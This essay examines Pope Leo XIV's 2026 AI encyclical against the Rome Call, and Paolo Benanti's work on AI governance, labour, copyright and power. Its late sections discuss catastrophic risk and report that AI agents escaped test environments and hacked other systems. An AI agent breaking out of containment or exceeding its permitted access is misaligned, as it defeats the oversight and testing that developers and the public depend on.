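Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, and presented it in person ten days later. It breaks most clearly with the Rome Call in its treatment of power. Leo argued that no technology is neutral, because its character comes from the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it". The Call's principle of responsibility covers only those who design and deploy AI. Leo's list also includes investors, who can decide which systems a company builds and how quickly.

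In paragraph 110, he also called for the "disarming" of AI. He meant this partly in terms of weapons, and warned that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face makes it easier to go to war. But he also meant freeing AI from a mentality of armed competition that he considered "also an economic and cognitive phenomenon". In this wider sense, a company that has never sold anything to an army can still take part in the competition by releasing a system too early to get ahead of a rival, even if it observes all six of the Call's principles.

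On 30 October, Leo told a meeting organised by the Academy for Life how he wanted people to apply the encyclical. He cited paragraphs 97 and 104 for the responsibility to guide, change and, where necessary, refuse particular uses of AI (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). The Call's principles do not include refusal; they describe how to build a system well, on the assumption that someone will build it.

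He cited paragraphs 198 to 200 for the rule that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples were people placed on a list of suspects or recorded in a border-control database. Facial recognition can add people to either, so he was asking for more than the transparency the Call's signatories had wanted. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Call does not mention.

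The two texts are close on the benefits of AI. Leo quoted paragraph 161, in which he treats access to care, knowledge, tools and opportunities as a matter of justice. The principle of inclusion in the signed Rome Call has a similar aim, although the campaign's website has since reduced it to non-discrimination.

### Did Leo go far enough?

Both the encyclical and the Vatican's wider work on AI had admirers outside the Church. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads an organisation concerned with AI risks, praised the Vatican for "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*.

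The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomed the encyclical but objected, in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), that Leo never challenges the industry's basic aim of building machines that imitate people and take over their tasks. Acemoglu thinks this aim is a mistake because humans and machines are good at different things. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error among other people, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. He wants developers to build tools that extend human skills, such as diagnostic systems for electricians or systems that help nurses interpret symptoms.

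Supporters of automation answer that governments can tax the gains and share them out. Acemoglu replies that forty years of digital automation have concentrated wealth at the top and eliminated many middle-skill jobs, while productivity growth has been disappointing. He sees little reason to expect better from a more powerful technology controlled by fewer companies.

His argument that people and machines have different abilities is losing force. He wrote in June 2026 that AI had yet to show genuine creativity, a claim that is hard to maintain after the mathematics AI systems produced that autumn. As machines improve at what people do best, a mixed team has less of an advantage over a machine working alone. Acemoglu's point about who gains from automation and Leo's concern for dignity still hold, since neither depends on people being better at the work.

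Leo was also closer to Acemoglu's position than the objection suggests. Acemoglu himself quotes a passage in which Leo complains that workers have to adapt to machines when designers could be making machines "to work with those who work". The Call's signatories had written in 2020 that technology should support people and not gradually replace them. But neither text contains an instruction for developers to give up the goal of building a machine that can do everything a person can.

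The launch raised a different problem because Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, joined Leo for the presentation. One defense of the invitation is that a pope who wants developers to change course has to talk to them, and that Olah had to listen in public to criticism of his own industry. The case against it is much like the case against the Rome Call. Anthropic is a competitor in the race that Leo wants to disarm, and appearing beside the pope helps its reputation whether or not the company changes anything.

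### Does the encyclical complete the Rome Call?

Benanti told Decode39 that *Magnifica Humanitas* was the "culmination" of a journey whose first important step was the Rome Call. The Academy's president expressed a similar view in the Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro*, saying that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today" because AI cannot decide on its own what is right or what deserves protection. There is plainly some continuity between the two texts, as both start from human dignity, oppose replacing people with machines and insist on human responsibility.

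But Benanti also said in the same interview that the encyclical's central idea, the "technocratic paradigm", came from *Laudato si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The term describes the habit of treating everything as an object of control and efficiency. The Rome Call does not include this idea, and it does not cover the concentration of computing power in a few companies, the ownership of data or autonomous weapons. Where Leo is most critical of the industry, he draws more on *Laudato si'* than on the Rome Call, which two technology companies helped to launch.

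Some in the Vatican expected Leo to correct the earlier approach. *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that the head of a papal academy made this prediction before the encyclical appeared. The Rome Call is an ethical code, so "culmination" is too strong, though it is fair to say that the Call gave the Vatican contacts and experience that it later used.

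Leo's October speech shows how much the Rome Call left undone. He told the Academy's guests that many ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the most urgent need is for institutions able to put them into practice. He wanted shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He was thinking mainly of international institutions, which will take years to build. The Academy could start sooner by asking each company that signed the Call to publish a yearly account of what it has changed, and by letting an outsider check it.

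## What has he worked for at the UN and in Italy, and which dangers of AI does he stress?

In his two main public posts, on the UN's advisory body on AI and Italy's commission on AI and the media, Benanti could only advise. In both posts, and in his books and interviews, he has worried mostly about the people and companies that control AI. He talks less about AI that nobody controls, although in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

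### The UN advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. That December, just after the body had met in New York, Benanti described its job in a Vatican Media interview, *L’Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023). Its members were first to "photograph" what was happening, including both the risks of AI and its benefits, such as better medical care. They were then to offer a framework within which states could seek agreements.

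The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members had looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of them. They recommended:

- an international scientific panel to report on what AI can do and what risks it brings
- a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year
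- an exchange for technical standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills
- a global framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office inside the UN secretariat.

They also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet, so the plan lacked the kind of independent supervision that Leo XIV asked for two years later.

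Benanti's contribution to the joint report can't be separated from those of the other members. The global fund fits his remark to Vatican Media that AI multiplies wealth in places that are already rich and can deepen poverty in poor ones, but members from poorer countries had at least as much reason to want it.

Governments promised the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly set them up in August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's forty experts over American opposition. As the panel prepared to present its work, a Vatican diplomat called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, which is half as often as the advisory body wanted. Neither the panel nor the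 dialogue can bind a government or a company, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

### The Italian commission

In January 2024, Benanti took over as chair of a commission that studies how AI affects publishing and journalism, part of the department for information and publishing in the Italian prime minister's office. Its first chair, former prime minister Giuliano Amato, had resigned after Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni made clear that his appointment had not been her idea.

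Italian newspapers were worried about AI because developers were training models on their articles without paying, and because cheap synthetic text and video made it harder for readers to know what to trust. The commission's general answer was to make AI-generated material traceable and give publishers more control over the use of their work.

Italy passed a general AI law, number 132, in September 2025, and it deals with all the commission's subjects, though not always as publishers hoped:

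- **Journalism:** the use of AI in the media must not harm press freedom, pluralism or the accuracy and fairness of the news. This is a principle, with no penalty of its own.
- **Copyright:** developers may train on works that they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. That largely confirms existing European rules. The law also protects work made with the help of AI, provided that it results from a human author's intellectual effort.
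- **Disinformation:** anyone who harms a person by spreading a deceptive AI-generated image, video or voice without that person's consent can go to prison for one to five years.
- **Labelling:** the government's 2024 bill would have required a visible mark on AI-generated content. Parliament removed this, so the matter falls to the European Union's AI Act, which has labelling duties of its own.

The commission probably helped bring these subjects to the government's attention, but European law was already pushing Italy in the same direction on most of them.

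People often confuse this commission with two other Italian bodies. One is a committee of experts, including Benanti, that drafted the national AI strategy for 2024 to 2026, which covers research, industry, public administration and training. The other is the labour ministry's ethics committee, which deals with AI at work.

In June 2026, a book review in the newspaper Corriere della Sera described Benanti as the current chair of the publishing commission. His publisher, Laterza, reposted the review as *Non si vede ma è ovunque Il potere nell'era dell'AI*. The same page also describes him as a current member of the UN advisory body, which finished its work in 2024, so it is weak evidence that he still chairs the Italian commission.

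### Landlords and datalords

Benanti warns most consistently about private control of digital systems. In an interview that IHU Unisinos (2022) published in Portuguese, he compared technology companies to medieval landlords. Just as a landlord let a poor peasant work the land and took half the harvest, a "datalord" lets people use a service and takes the valuable data they produce.

In September 2026, Benanti used phones as a more everyday example. "We are all part of the game," he said, according to Kathpress, "but we don't decide on the rules." Someone who pays 1,000 or 1,500 euros for a phone owns the aluminium and glass but has only a licence for the software, so the manufacturer can still decide how the owner uses it.

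In *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"), the book Corriere reviewed, he calls this "computational power". Kings and states were visible, he writes, but this power sits in a network or an algorithm and can still shape opinions, habits and even identity. He also recounts how the makers of personal computers boasted of taking computing away from IBM, whose mainframes ran the operations of companies and governments. Their successors now control much of the daily life of billions of people, which IBM never did.

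His figures can be imprecise. He told Vatican Media in 2023 that nine companies, each worth more than a trillion dollars, were producing the great innovations in AI, but only five technology companies were worth that much at the time. The concentration he described was still real, with even fewer companies of that size than he claimed.

Benanti's latest book, *Il caso Guillou*, is about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned Guillou in 2025 after he helped issue arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and others. American online services and payment cards stopped working for him, though he lives in Europe and no court had convicted him. According to Zazoom's *Padre Benanti* (2026), a summary of an Italian newspaper interview, Benanti concludes from the case that big technology companies are more powerful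 than states.

The case is alarming, but it supports a different lesson at least as well, because a state gave the order and the companies obeyed it. Guillou lacked protection from the American government, which could act against him through firms that Europeans depend on. If Europe had its own payment cards and email services, the sanctions would have hurt him much less, even if those services had been just as large and also privately owned.

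### Who pays for AI

Benanti told Vatican Media that people who marvel at ChatGPT forget the workers who helped to make it. After a language model has learned from huge quantities of text which words go together, people compare its answers and mark the better ones, and developers use those judgements to refine it. Many of these workers live in very poor places and are, he said, "underpaid". He also pointed to the environmental harm from the electricity and the rare minerals in the hardware, and feared that the poorest countries would bear it.

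Benanti expected office workers in rich countries to suffer too. The first industrial machines reduced the need for many manual workers, whereas AI replaces some mental work and so threatens the jobs that support the middle class. He thought this could be "devastating" for the cohesion of democratic states unless governments managed it with social justice in mind.

Pope Leo XIV and Benanti have both used the word "colonialism" to warn about AI. In August 2026 Leo told Catholic legislators that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Two months later, ABC News reported Benanti's warning that changes to Australian copyright law risked a "new form of colonialism". The Australian government had refused in 2025 to let developers train on copyrighted work without permission. By October 2026 it seemed ready to change the law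 to attract companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and billions in investment (Terao, 2026, *Se l'Australia diventa un paradiso per violare il copyright*). Terao blamed a fear of missing out, which she thinks is weakening governments' ability to regulate.

The comparison is partly right, because a foreign company takes local songs and news reports as raw material and sells the finished product back to the people who supplied them. But Australia is a rich democracy whose parliament can refuse, an option colonised peoples did not have. Italy's law also already lets developers train on work whose owners have not opted out, so anyone who calls a similar Australian rule colonial would have to explain why Italy's is not.

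### Stories, enemies and the language of freedom

Benanti thinks language models are politically dangerous because they can tell stories. He said in 2023 that stories help form public opinion, so someone could use these machines to increase social hatred or create enemies where none exist. In his account, language could already be used this way, but AI makes it easier.

By 2026 his focus had moved from false content to the systems that choose what people see. In *La nuova logica del dominio* he argues that recommendation algorithms and personalised filters shape how users think and decide, and organise "social immaturity". He seems to mean that people get used to having their choices made for them. This claim is bolder than the one about propaganda and harder to test, because researchers can count false stories but can't easily show that a person would have been more mature with a different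 news feed.

He blames the technology industry's political vocabulary too. Benanti (2026), in *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, a newspaper article from May, took apart three of its favourite terms:

- "Democratisation" once meant better voting, institutions and civil rights. Now it means making something widely available, without asking what made it reliable. Journalism without professional editors, he argues, produces more propaganda and no more freedom.
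- "Decentralisation" sounds like sharing power among citizens. In practice it often moves power from bodies that answer to voters to companies and software developers that don't.
- "Freedom of expression" is a limit on what governments may do to speakers. Technology companies have turned it into a reason why elected parliaments may not regulate platforms.

The last point is the strongest, because it depends on who holds the right and against whom. Benanti's evidence for the others is weaker. He wrote that a thousand Bitcoin addresses hold 40% of the currency, but a single address can belong to an exchange that keeps coins for many customers. He also called the whole vocabulary a vehicle for the radical right, but many people on the left have wanted decentralised networks, often for the reason he gives for distrusting big companies.

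### Is he worried about catastrophe?

Early in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The Italian news site Open.online asked why they didn't stop if the danger was so real. Its headline quoted Benanti: "I fear natural stupidity more." Zazoom's *L’apocalisse con l’AI quanto c’è da fidarsi degli allarmi delle Big Tech* (2026) carries the article's headline and opening.

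It is unclear whether he was answering Amodei. He used nearly the same words in a German newspaper interview that Kathpress reported six days later. There he explained that he feared the people who control AI, and that the problem was how we regulate technology, not technology itself. In its subheading, Kathpress wrote that he saw the greatest danger in regulation, which is close to the opposite of what he said.

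Other Italian commentators were more suspicious of the company heads. Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c’è la sfida* treated their appeals for caution as a strategy that could make large companies look responsible, help them steer future rules in their favour and make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market. That may be partly right, but a company can also profit from a true warning, so finding out whether AI is dangerous requires examining the AI itself.

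Benanti signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The organisers named him among the notable signatories in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and AFP also reported his endorsement in an article on SpaceDaily.

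Benanti's signature and his remark about stupidity are more compatible than they first seem, because he can fear AI and still fear its owners more. The statement's introduction lists lost freedom, dignity and control along with extinction, and its condition about public support concerns who gets to decide, which is Benanti's usual question. In 2023 he had already told Vatican Media that a machine has no conscience or will of its own, but that people who give it goals without thinking can still bring about catastrophic results. His example of a machine with a goal was a robot vacuum cleaner, which is told to clean the house and works out how to do it. If its only goal were a spotless floor, the family's absence would help it meet that goal.

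The condition about safety is harder to reconcile with the slogan, because someone who feared only the people in charge would ask for better people or for laws to restrain them. By signing, Benanti also accepted that scientists don't yet know how to keep such a machine under control, and that nobody should build one until they do. This position goes further than his usual objections to particular uses of a technology.

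### The case for fearing the machine

Some researchers think the Vatican has concentrated on AI's present harms and neglected what may come next. The Verge described their campaign in an article, *The race to AGI-pill the pope*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of mental work, and to "AGI-pill" someone is to convince them that it is coming soon. If these researchers are right, a Church that prepares only for biased loan software and badly paid data workers will not be ready for machines that can do almost any job, including building better machines.

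Events in 2026 strengthened their case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

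Christiano is harder to dismiss than a chief executive. He had changed his mind and become more worried, and Semafor pictured Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, as among those backing such warnings. Christiano was about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so he is not a complete outsider, but it is hard to see what he would gain by frightening people.

Benanti's remark about natural stupidity doesn't answer Christiano, because fearing the people who control AI assumes that somebody controls it, which Christiano doubts. Benanti's older account of the danger, with its example of the vacuum cleaner, has held up better than this newer remark. He said in 2023 that machines able to choose their own means need very broad "ethical guardrails", and an agent that breaks out of a test has found a means its developers never intended.

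### One cause for both kinds of harm?

Benanti could make a stronger reply from things he has already said. He could argue that present harms and future catastrophes both come from unaccountable power. When no one with authority is watching, a company can pay data workers as little as it likes and release an agent before it understands how the agent behaves. Competition pushes it to do both. An outsider with the right to inspect the company, publish the findings and stop a release would help the workers and everyone else, so on this view nobody has to choose between caring about data workers and caring about extinction.

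Much of this is convincing. The public knows about the escaped agents largely because the companies chose to disclose them. The heads of those companies said they wanted to slow down and then kept going. An outside authority could have made them all slow down together.

But accountability would not be enough. A public laboratory with honest managers, well-paid staff and parliamentary oversight could still build a machine it couldn't control, because the technical problem would be the same. Its managers would have better reasons to stop, but they would still need a way to know when to stop.

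The two kinds of harm can also call for opposite remedies. Anyone who mainly fears the datalord will want more companies and countries to develop AI, and models that anyone can download. A few closely watched laboratories look safer to someone who mainly fears loss of control, because each new developer is another place where things could go wrong. Benanti sided with the second group on the most powerful systems when he signed the superintelligence statement, but most of his writing about company power supports the first. A strict public regulator could satisfy both, provided that its rules weren't ones that only the largest companies can afford to follow, as Domani's critics expect.
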